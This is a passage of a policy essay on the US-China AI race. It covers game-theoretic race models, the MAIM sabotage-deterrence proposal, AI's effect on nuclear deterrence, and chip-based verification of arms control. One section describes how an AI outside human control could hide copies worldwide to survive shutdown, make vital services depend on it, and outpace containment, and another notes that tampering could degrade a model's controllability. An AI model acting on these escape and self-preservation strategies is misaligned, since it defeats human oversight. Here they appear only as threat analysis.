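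The algebra is correct, but Tan assumes that if one player does not deploy, the other will. Once the table includes an outcome in which both hold back, the size of the disaster matters again. In the last row, a player should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below about 55%. If a disaster meant a loss of 2,000, that threshold would rise to about 97%.

Tan answers that the race has already begun, so a player should expect its rival to speed up. That might be true in the last weeks before someone deploys a decisive system, but it is much less convincing for late 2026, when no such system exists and it is unclear whether China is trying to build one. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If the loser could expect 45% of the value of a successful AI, neither player in the table's example would gain by deploying first.

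In Tan's most worrying result, players who think they are more careful than their rivals have an extra reason to race, because coming first seems to make a disaster less likely. This reason becomes stronger as the potential disaster gets worse. Fear of losing control can therefore speed up a race if each side trusts only itself. Several heads of AI companies have justified their work in roughly this way.

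#### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing while accepting two assumptions behind the case for it: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally. If so, a rival that saw the United States about to succeed would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project. An AI powerful enough to defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

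They conclude that the United States and China are in a stag hunt, because each would prefer that neither built superintelligence. Under their payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. This threshold is low because they assign a high payoff to mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50%.

Katzke and Futerman's example shows how easily the answer can change. Suppose the United States thinks that superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, but that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States holds back. If American leaders consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. They would hold back only if they thought the chance of China building it was below 10%, which is why Katzke and Futerman emphasise ways to check what each side is doing.

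The argument about democracy is less likely to influence the people who decide. Citizens have good reason to fear a government with that much power, but a leader who expects to control the AI might want it more for the same reason.

#### Changing what the rival does

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma in the table and revise two of its payoffs. They cut the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, so they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. They need the further benefits they expect from cooperation, such as shared safety research,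 to make mutual restraint worth more than racing alone.

They argue more persuasively that a government can affect what its rival does. Restraint, together with agreements or threats, might keep China from racing, while an American crash programme might provoke China into it. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. This is a large exception, but nobody has shown that it applies to China.

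Rendall and colleagues extend this argument. Two of the three also wrote the earlier paper, so their agreement with it is not independent support. They warn that the United States could lose the race, that the race could lead to war, and that humanity could lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races also carried the risk of defeat or war, but no one would win if humanity lost control of the AI.

Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead would give the United States time to make AI safe. They argue that the lead would help only if China did not attack before the United States could use it, and if American leaders used the time for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives Aschenbrenner some support, since a team with a long lead can be more cautious. But a country has to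 race to get that lead, and the same model predicts very little caution while the contest is close, as it is now, with Chinese AI models only some months behind.

#### When the two sides see different games

These arguments against racing are strong if both governments believe that losing control is likely and would be very harmful. But governments may disagree about this, and one that takes the danger lightly is enough to start a race that the other does not want. Suppose American officials put the harm from a disaster at 100 and Chinese officials put it at 200. With these values in the table, the Americans will race whatever China does. The Chinese would prefer to hold back, but they will race too once they realise that the Americans will.

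Tan doubts that an accident would change such a government's mind, because even a serious one would leave the prize for winning as large as before. But the table suggests that an accident could matter if it convinced both governments that the harm from a disaster would be 200 rather than 100, since each would then want to hold back if it trusted the other to do so. The break-in at Hugging Face was a small warning of this kind, but it is not known to have led either government to slow AI development.

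## Deterrence: whether threats can restrain AI development

A government that cannot persuade its rival to slow down may threaten it instead. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. A state can deter by punishment, hurting the actor afterwards, or by denial, making the act unlikely to succeed. A country that fears invasion uses punishment when it aims missiles at the invader's cities, and denial when it mines its own beaches. Nuclear deterrence relied mostly on punishment. The best-known proposal for deterring a bid for AI dominance relies mostly on denial, because states would threaten to wreck the project itself.

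### What nuclear stability rested on

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first attack. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction (MAD), and it depended on several conditions:

- Each side had second-strike capability, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage after an enemy's first attack. Missile submarines provided much of it, because they are hard to find.
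- The forbidden act was easy to recognise. Nobody could mistake a volley of nuclear missiles for routine business.
- The victim would know whom to punish, since radar and satellites could show where the missiles had come from.
- The threat was credible enough. Leaders might doubt that an enemy would really retaliate, but even a small chance of losing dozens of cities was too much.
- Neither side could gain by striking first, because the other would still have enough weapons to answer.

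Wildeford and Delaney give a similar list in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They add that nuclear weapons are inert, so their owner is unlikely to lose control of them, and that both sides understood how the arrangement worked.

These conditions changed what military strength could achieve. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), compares earlier wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He likens a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

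Historians dispute how stable MAD was. John Lewis Gaddis gave nuclear weapons part of the credit for the "long peace" after 1945, while others think the memory of two world wars would have been enough to keep the peace. There were also alarming errors in the warning systems. In November 1979 American computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into them. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported missile launches that had not happened, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Both governments also kept looking for ways out of MAD, such as missile defence and better methods of tracking submarines, which suggests that neither fully trusted it.

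### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues share Aschenbrenner's view that the first state to have superintelligence could dominate all the others. It might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Other governments could not rely on its promise to use this power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of its AI. They therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

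Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is based on states' threats to sabotage a rival's AI development. Their options range from covertly degrading a training run to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, backed by the threat of a wider conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* more cautiously describes it as a situation that states "may soon enter". The cautious version fits the evidence better. In *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, states were not visibly using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. By late 2026 neither the United States nor China had publicly threatened to attack the other's AI projects. Their data centres are vulnerable, but this deters a government only if it expects someone to exploit the vulnerability.

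The proposal also includes steps to make such deterrence safer. Governments would tell each other which kinds of AI project they would not tolerate, and agree on a ladder of responses so that no government's first response was a missile strike. They would build large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and gradually accept inspections. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals took it for a bid for dominance. This would leave their most valuable projects open to attack, much as the superpowers left themselves open to attack in 1972 by agreeing to limit their missile defences.

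The right level of security would be hard to find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security has to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival governments to see what a project is doing and sabotage it. A company cannot easily build defences that only foreign intelligence services can get through.

#### Preventing development

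MAD discouraged the use of weapons that both sides already had, whereas MAIM would discourage a state from building advanced AI. This makes MAIM more like a preventive strike on a nuclear programme than like MAD. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Strikes on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and was at war with Iran eight months later. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, after China had the bomb, but neither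 government attacked. MAIM would require the United States and China to credibly threaten the kind of attack that nuclear powers have so far been unwilling to carry out against each other.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI

#### Recognising the forbidden act

In 1949, American weather aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. Some senior officials still refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over, according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute. The essay argues that there is unlikely to be a comparable way to detect superintelligence, and that people may take some time to realise it exists.

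Hendrycks proposes a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. It is also hard to tell when a company has crossed the line. Researchers might approve every experiment an AI proposes, then one in ten, and a year later only read a monthly summary, with no single day on which the research became automatic. A government could draw the line earlier, at models capable of such research, but a model trained to be better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too.

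Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence has never needed exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This shows that a vague threat can coexist with restraint, though rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A government also has to decide to attack a power grid, whereas AI companies improve their models every day as ordinary business. A vague threat is less useful against these companies because they may not know they are approaching a red line.

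#### Seeing the rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would watch chips, computing capacity and data centres, and could miss better algorithms, model designs and uses of data. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers did on comparable models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

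Spying could fill some of the gaps, but a spy who finds out how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival has a strong reason to keep all spies out. The rival may also spread false information to make its progress look slower. MIRI points out that the plan for inspections is circular, because states are supposed to win access by threatening sabotage but need that access to know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, though this would look like blackmail.

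Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but accurate information matters more when a doctrine encourages states to act on what they think they see.

#### Destroying a project

Sabotage is easiest when a project depends on one place. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners could not easily move them underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney are less confident that sabotage would work, because developers could spread training across many sites, move it after an attack or build protected facilities. A determined government might pay the extra cost of these measures.

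Bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of a model's weights stored elsewhere, so the owner can resume work on other machines. Copying can also make sabotage less necessary, because a state that steals its rival's weights may keep up without attacking anything. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a supporter of MAIM argued that such theft is a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two sides.

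Most sabotage would probably only delay AI development, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. MIRI compares this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises that simulated an AI race, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

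Even if sabotage worked, it might be a poor deterrent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state which stops its programme to avoid an attack loses roughly what it would have lost in the attack, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid that loss. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might choose less alarming methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. These are real benefits, but slowing and monitoring a race is less than what "deterrence" usually means.

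#### Attribution and credibility

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not need attribution, because sabotage stops a project whether or not the victim knows who did it. This is true for denial, but the victim's uncertainty is still dangerous. When tensions are high, an ordinary fire at a data centre could look like an attack, and a third country could carry out a real attack hoping that somebody else would get the blame.

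A state considering sabotage also has to fear retaliation. In 2018 the American government announced that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Milder retaliation might not deter them. Karl Mueller, a defence analyst who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that answering an attack on AI with an equal one may not deter the side that is behind, just as a chess player would gladly trade a rook for a queen. Mueller adds that China might not want to stop American progress if it expected to copy the results and use them better.

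Cyberattacks are a more credible threat than missile strikes because they are less likely to start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who prefer deterrence to racing, warn that this option could disappear if AI projects became very hard to hack. Only missile strikes would then be left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely MAIM is to hold. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The product is about 25%. The inputs are personal judgements, but the exercise shows that MAIM can seem plausible at every step and still be unlikely overall.

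### When a state would strike

A simple calculation shows how much depends on information. Suppose a state is considering whether to sabotage a rival's project. It gains from doing so when:

(chance of success) × (chance the rival gains dominance) × (loss if it does) > (cost of retaliation)

If the loss is 100, the harm from retaliation is 10 and the chance of success is 0.5, the state should strike when it estimates the rival's chance of dominance at more than 0.2, which is 10 / (0.5 × 100). The table shows how this threshold changes.

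| Situation | Chance of success | Loss | Cost | Strike above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0.2 |
| The rival protects its data centres | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| It takes three attacks to have the same effect | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 0.6 |
| The rival would retaliate heavily | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 0.8 |
| The state could live with the rival's lead | 0.5 | 25 | 10 | 0.8 |
| The state expects total ruin | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 |

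An estimate that is too high or too low can leave the state worse off. In the starting case, suppose the rival's real chance of dominance is 0.1 but spies estimate it at 0.3. The state strikes and loses 10 to avoid an expected loss of only 5. If the real chance is 0.4 and the spies' estimate is 0.15, the state holds back, although a strike would have avoided an expected loss of 20.

Fairly good intelligence still leads to many mistakes when real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 large AI projects will give the rival dominance unless somebody stops them. An intelligence agency raises the alarm over 80% of the dangerous projects and 20% of the harmless ones, which makes 26 alarms, 18 of them false. A project that raises an alarm has about a 0.31 chance of being dangerous. This is above the threshold of 0.2, so the state strikes all 26, hitting 18 harmless projects and missing two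 dangerous ones. If the state expects total ruin, the threshold is only 0.02. The 74 projects that raise no alarm are then also too risky to leave alone, because two of them are dangerous, a chance of about 0.027. The state would attack all 100 projects regardless of what its intelligence agency reported.

Arnold's article for AI Frontiers describes how fear could make this worse, since each side may attack first because it thinks the other is about to. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten the period when nobody knows who has which capabilities. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that speed encourages developers to neglect safety. Openness would reduce false alarms without speeding up the race, but a state close to winning has little reason to be open.

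#### A credible threat may still fail

The calculation shows when a state would be willing to strike, but deterrence also depends on what the rival does. Suppose a project costs the rival 20, would bring it a benefit of 100, and is certain to succeed unless somebody sabotages it. If sabotage works half the time, the project still has an expected net value of 30, so the rival goes ahead. Sabotage would have to work more than 80% of the time to make the project a bad investment. But if the other state would lose 100 from the project's success and 10 from retaliation, it is willing to strike when sabotage has more than a 10% chance of working.

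Between those two figures, one side builds and the other attacks, which leads to a series of preventive strikes even though both governments are acting sensibly. If sabotage works half the time, the attacker could deter the project only by threatening more than 30 units of additional damage, perhaps to things unrelated to AI. MIRI similarly concludes that denial alone is probably too weak to outweigh such a large prize, and that adding punishment brings back the risk of escalation. A Lowy Institute article that draws on the "suicide region" argument goes further and calls the belief that deterrence will save us a delusion.

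A state can also give itself less reason to fear its rival's success. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever military uses an adversary finds for AI. They take this idea from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the table, resilience lowers the loss from 100 towards 25, so a government can wait for better evidence before doing anything drastic. Resilience is also useful if the rival turns out not to be racing. However, nobody knows exactly which weapons to prepare for.

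### Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

How much a state stands to lose in the AI race depends largely on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this the most important question about the race. The winner will not rule the world if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, because it still cannot safely invade a nuclear power. But if AI breaks deterrence, international security is in grave danger whoever wins.

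Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to break nuclear deterrence by using advanced sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and swarms of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib are unsure it will. The weapons are based on old technology, and many are on submarines hundreds of feet underwater, where churning seawater limits what any sensor can detect. The systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to attack.

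They worry at least as much about how governments would react to the fear of losing their deterrent. An American president might give more officers the authority to launch, in case drones killed the president first. Other states might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the launch. A weaker state might threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. These measures would all make accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely.

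There are precedents for such reactions. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for launching a retaliatory strike if the leadership is cut off, and North Korea announced in 2022 that it would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) is more reassuring about automation. It notes that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, and argues that any leader is unlikely to give up so important a decision. But it warns that manoeuvring missiles guided with the help of AI could cut the time for that decision from 15–30 minutes to under 10.

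#### Why a disarming strike would be hard

Against the more alarming claims, Fearon argues that AI would have to make a huge number of things go right at once, in an operation nobody could test beforehand. An attacker that had to destroy 100 separate targets, with an independent 99% chance of destroying each, would destroy all of them only 37% of the time. A single surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Better AI would raise the 99%, but the attacker could never be sure by how much.

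The defender can also respond by isolating its command systems more thoroughly, adding decoys and moving its submarines. Fearon repeats a suggestion that the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior if AI ever made the oceans transparent. A near-perfect missile defence would encourage rivals to deliver bombs in other ways, such as smuggling them in among drug shipments. Fearon accepts that adapting could be expensive and dangerous, but thinks only something like mind control would let an attacker feel safe.

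AI would help the defender too. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that AI will speed up the long contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them, but not end it. An AI that is good at spotting submarines could also control underwater drones that imitate them, or insert false pictures into an enemy's satellite images. The confusion might make leaders afraid to strike first, or drive them to build more weapons and spy more aggressively. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees much hype about AI transforming deterrence and treats the case for MAIM as an example.

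Fearon has the better argument about whether a disarming strike would work, since it depends more on the attacker's uncertainty than on any limit to what AI can do. Karl Mueller's point about beliefs partly answers Fearon, because a government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may take all the risks that Goldstein and Salib describe.

Nuclear weapons would not protect all of a country's interests, however. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine's survival was not important enough to the United States to risk a nuclear exchange. Goldstein and Salib think that a country that lost the AI race might lose many such proxy conflicts while remaining safe at home. If the United States lost the race, it could be unable to prevent Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

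If nuclear deterrence survives, a rival's superintelligence is less threatening and a missile strike on its data centres is more dangerous. A state then has two reasons not to strike, which weakens the threat MAIM relies on. A lasting peace based on MAIM would depend on a narrow set of beliefs, because MAIM's logic is strongest when leaders believe that nuclear deterrence is about to fail but still trust it to keep the fighting limited after they attack.

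### Deterring an AI system outside human control

Even a perfect system of threats between governments would not restrain an AI system that had already escaped its operators. Deterring the system itself by punishment would require threatening something it values. The system would also have to understand the threat, believe it, and expect to be better off if it held back. A model that expects its developer to replace it next month, for example, has little to lose by disobeying unless the developer can credibly offer it something better.

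The obvious threat to make against an AI is to shut it down, but this works only if people can find every copy. Copies hidden around the world would give the AI something like second-strike capability, since it could keep running after the first attempt to stop it. The AI might also deter people from trying if hospitals and power companies depended on it, because switching it off could do so much harm that officials would hesitate.

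Denial is more promising. Isolating a model, limiting what it can reach and keeping backups of important systems make a harmful act less likely to succeed. These measures can stop an AI that has no goals and makes a random error, and they may also discourage one that weighs its chances of success. They become less reliable as the AI gets better than its guards at finding weaknesses, and a superintelligence would by definition be much better at this than they are.

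The Modern War Institute essay finds no equivalent to this problem in the nuclear age. Even the doomsday machine that people feared during the Cold War was a simple object with no will of its own.

The essay also suggests that an enemy might use false data or other tampering to damage the features that keep an advanced AI under control, and that states might eventually declare some kinds of interference off limits. This complicates MAIM, whose mildest option is to secretly degrade a rival's training run. A saboteur who meant only to make a model less capable might instead make it less controllable, and the developer might not notice. Stopping the run altogether would avoid that danger but would be harder to hide and more likely to provoke retaliation.

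## Arms control: whether limits on AI can be agreed and verified

Rivals who cannot safely threaten each other may still be able to bargain. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that enemies can cooperate over weapons without trusting each other, because each gains if war becomes less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) starts from the same idea, that one side's loss in a war is not always the other's gain, since both sides lose if a false alarm starts a nuclear war.

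Schelling and Halperin used "arms control" to cover treaties, hotlines, unspoken understandings and even the purchase of extra weapons, if those weapons made a surprise attack less tempting. Many later writers use the term more narrowly, only for agreed limits. The United States and China took a first step towards arms control for AI in the broad sense in 2026, when they agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. They still have none in the narrow sense, because neither has agreed to limit what it builds.

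### What the nuclear negotiations depended on

The American committee whose work led to the Baruch Plan concluded in early 1946 that inspection alone would not work. Most of the steps towards a bomb, from mining uranium to running a reactor, were also steps towards nuclear power, so an inspector who found a reactor would still have to guess what its owner intended. The committee proposed that an international authority own or run every dangerous plant. Any government that ran one itself would then be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose.

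Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no government could veto. The United States would keep its roughly nine bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Soviet scientists were already working on their own bomb.

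The talks on banning nuclear tests got further. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the Soviet Union feared they would also spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a scientist.

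Suppose, for illustration, that 70 unexplained tremors occur in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three inspections have a 37% chance of catching at least one test, and seven have a 68% chance. Seven is clearly better, but a suspicious senator could reject both. The governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance. They then carried out more tests underground than they had above ground.

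In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the Soviet Union had rejected inspections for fear of espionage. The two sides therefore relied on satellites, which could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. The United States was already fitting Minuteman missiles with three warheads each that could hit separate targets, and the agreement let it continue. By 1975 it had 550 of these missiles, carrying 1,650 warheads in total. The Soviet Union soon put multiple warheads on its own missiles.

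The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was much stricter. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and a ban is easier to check than a ceiling because one missile is enough to prove a breach. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, accepted inspectors, whose work was mostly counting and measuring. One type of banned Soviet missile looked the same from the outside as a permitted type, and Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

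Agreement was easier when the parties could count what they were limiting, detect cheating before it changed the military balance, and tell forbidden activities from permitted ones. It also helped if neither side was far ahead and both feared much the same thing. In 1946 almost all of these conditions were missing. By 1963 the Cuban missile crisis and radioactive fallout had given both governments something to fear, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States.

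Verification matters less when no party wants to cheat. The United States and Russia agreed to cut their arsenals in 2002 without adding any new verification measures. According to Baker, American intelligence agencies expected Russia to comply because it could not easily afford to keep the weapons. Good verification also does not ensure that a treaty lasts. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

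### Counting chips

The nuclear model that AI executives mention most often is the IAEA, which checks compliance with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers and install cameras to make sure none goes missing. An equivalent system for AI would probably track chips.

| | Plutonium and bomb-grade uranium | Advanced AI chips |
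|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of states | Mostly one Taiwanese company, using machines from one Dutch supplier |
| Signs of a hidden stock | Radiation, and particles in dust samples | Electricity use, heat and purchase records |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Tens of thousands of chips for a leading model |
| Civilian uses | Few | Almost any AI service |
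| Useful life | Centuries or longer | A few years |
| If the stock is seized later | No more bombs can be made from it | Models already trained on it can run elsewhere |

In some ways, AI chips are easier to monitor than plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium takes up less space than a grapefruit, whereas tens of thousands of AI chips need a large building and a lot of electricity. Smuggled chips also become outdated, so a country that evades controls has to keep smuggling.

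In their AI Frontiers article against the non-proliferation framework, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn do not think this is enough. They describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Chips do not meet that condition, because smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good ones. They add that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees, so there is no single threshold to guard. They would rather strengthen bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, that set standards for particular uses.

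This is a good argument against trying to keep AI out of most countries' hands, but a weaker one against an agreement between the United States and China. SALT I was not a cartel and did not try to stop other countries from getting missiles. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence, if it is possible, might give its first owner a lasting advantage. In that case there would be a threshold worth stopping countries from crossing, and aviation-style standards would not help much.

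#### Efficiency gains

Better training methods could undermine a limit on chips, as multiple warheads undermined SALT I's limit on missile launchers. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips for 100 days this year, and that new methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year. Training the same model in 100 days would take about 33,000 chips next year, 11,000 the year after and 3,700 the year after that. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the power needed would fall from 140 megawatts to about five over the three years.

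A site that draws 140 megawatts is hard to hide, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that hundreds or thousands of data centres exceed five megawatts. Most do not contain AI chips, and some run classified government networks that foreign inspectors will not be allowed to see. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of inspecting every data centre.

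How hard a limit is to maintain depends on the purpose of the agreement. To stop anyone from ever training a particular kind of model, the parties would have to lower the limit every year and inspect more and more ordinary businesses. If they only want to avoid being surprised by the other side's best model, the problem is smaller. A hidden site with 3,700 chips could train a model of the kind that was dangerous three years earlier, but the models trained at declared sites would have improved as well.

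#### Hidden sites and forbidden uses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests several ways to find undeclared chips. Satellites with infrared cameras can look for heat, and companies that supply data centres with specialised parts can report what they sell. Inspectors could visit a declared site during construction to check for hidden rooms, as they do at nuclear plants.

Inspectors who find AI chips must still work out how they are being used, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve customers with a permitted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban large-scale training, proposes limiting how fast chips can exchange data. This would restrict training more than customer use, because chips that train a model together must constantly share huge amounts of data,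 while those that serve customers can work in small groups. Inspectors could also monitor a building's electricity use, heat and network traffic from outside.

Training a model is getting harder to distinguish from serving customers. In the later stages of training, much of the computing power is used to run the model on tasks, which looks very similar to running it for customers. In 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal committee had the same difficulty distinguishing civilian from military uses of reactors. It proposed international ownership, but hardly anyone expects the United States or China to hand over its data centres.

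A different approach is to have the chips keep records. In a design by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which Baker builds on, chips occasionally store a kind of fingerprint of the weights they are training. An inspector can later ask the developer for a record of the training and check that it produces the same fingerprint. Inspectors need to check only a sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used 10% of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one chip used in the run. If it used 1%, the sample would have to be about ten times as large. But sampling can't detect a run on chips that the country never declared.

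### Timing, parity and a common danger

The IAEA aims to detect within about a month if enough plutonium for a bomb goes missing, because a state could turn it into a weapon in roughly that time. AI inspectors would have to catch the 100-day training run in the example before it finished. After that, the developer could copy the weights to another country, and closing the data centre would achieve little.

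Arms control inspectors have often had more time to detect violations than AI inspectors might have. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, although American officials dated the first tests to about 2008. The delay was embarrassing, but a few test flights did not change the military balance. A similar delay with AI would be disastrous if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others within a year, as Aschenbrenner expects, but would matter much less if progress stayed gradual.

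The United States and China also lack parity, at least in hardware, where China is far behind. If both countries froze their capacity today, China would accept a permanent disadvantage. If they agreed on an equal ceiling near the Chinese level, the United States would have to switch off most of what it has built. The gap between their models is smaller, but that gives Chinese leaders little reason to accept a freeze on hardware.

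Unequal rivals can sometimes reach an agreement by trading different things. SALT I let the Soviet Union have more missile launchers, partly because the United States had more bombers and a lead in missiles with multiple warheads. For AI, the United States could in principle offer China better access to chips in return for inspections, but this offer may be losing its value. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China wanted to build up its own industry and so had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

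The American and Chinese governments both fear that a machine could start a nuclear war or that a terrorist could use AI to make a biological weapon. But China's leaders also count threats to the Communist Party's rule among the dangers of AI, and an American government could not help with those. American officials, meanwhile, describe Chinese AI models themselves as dangerous. Both governments can therefore sincerely call for safe AI while worrying mainly about each other.

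### Baker's optimism and Daley's doubts

Baker thinks the difficulties of verification are manageable, meaning that for each one, some nuclear agreement faced an equal or greater difficulty and still worked. AI companies would worry about revealing secrets, but the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. Inspections would cost money and interrupt work, but by his rough estimate no more than nuclear inspections do. No inspection system for AI exists yet, but every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers let inspectors see medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

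His optimism depends on researchers developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on governments setting up a limited system that they can expand quickly.

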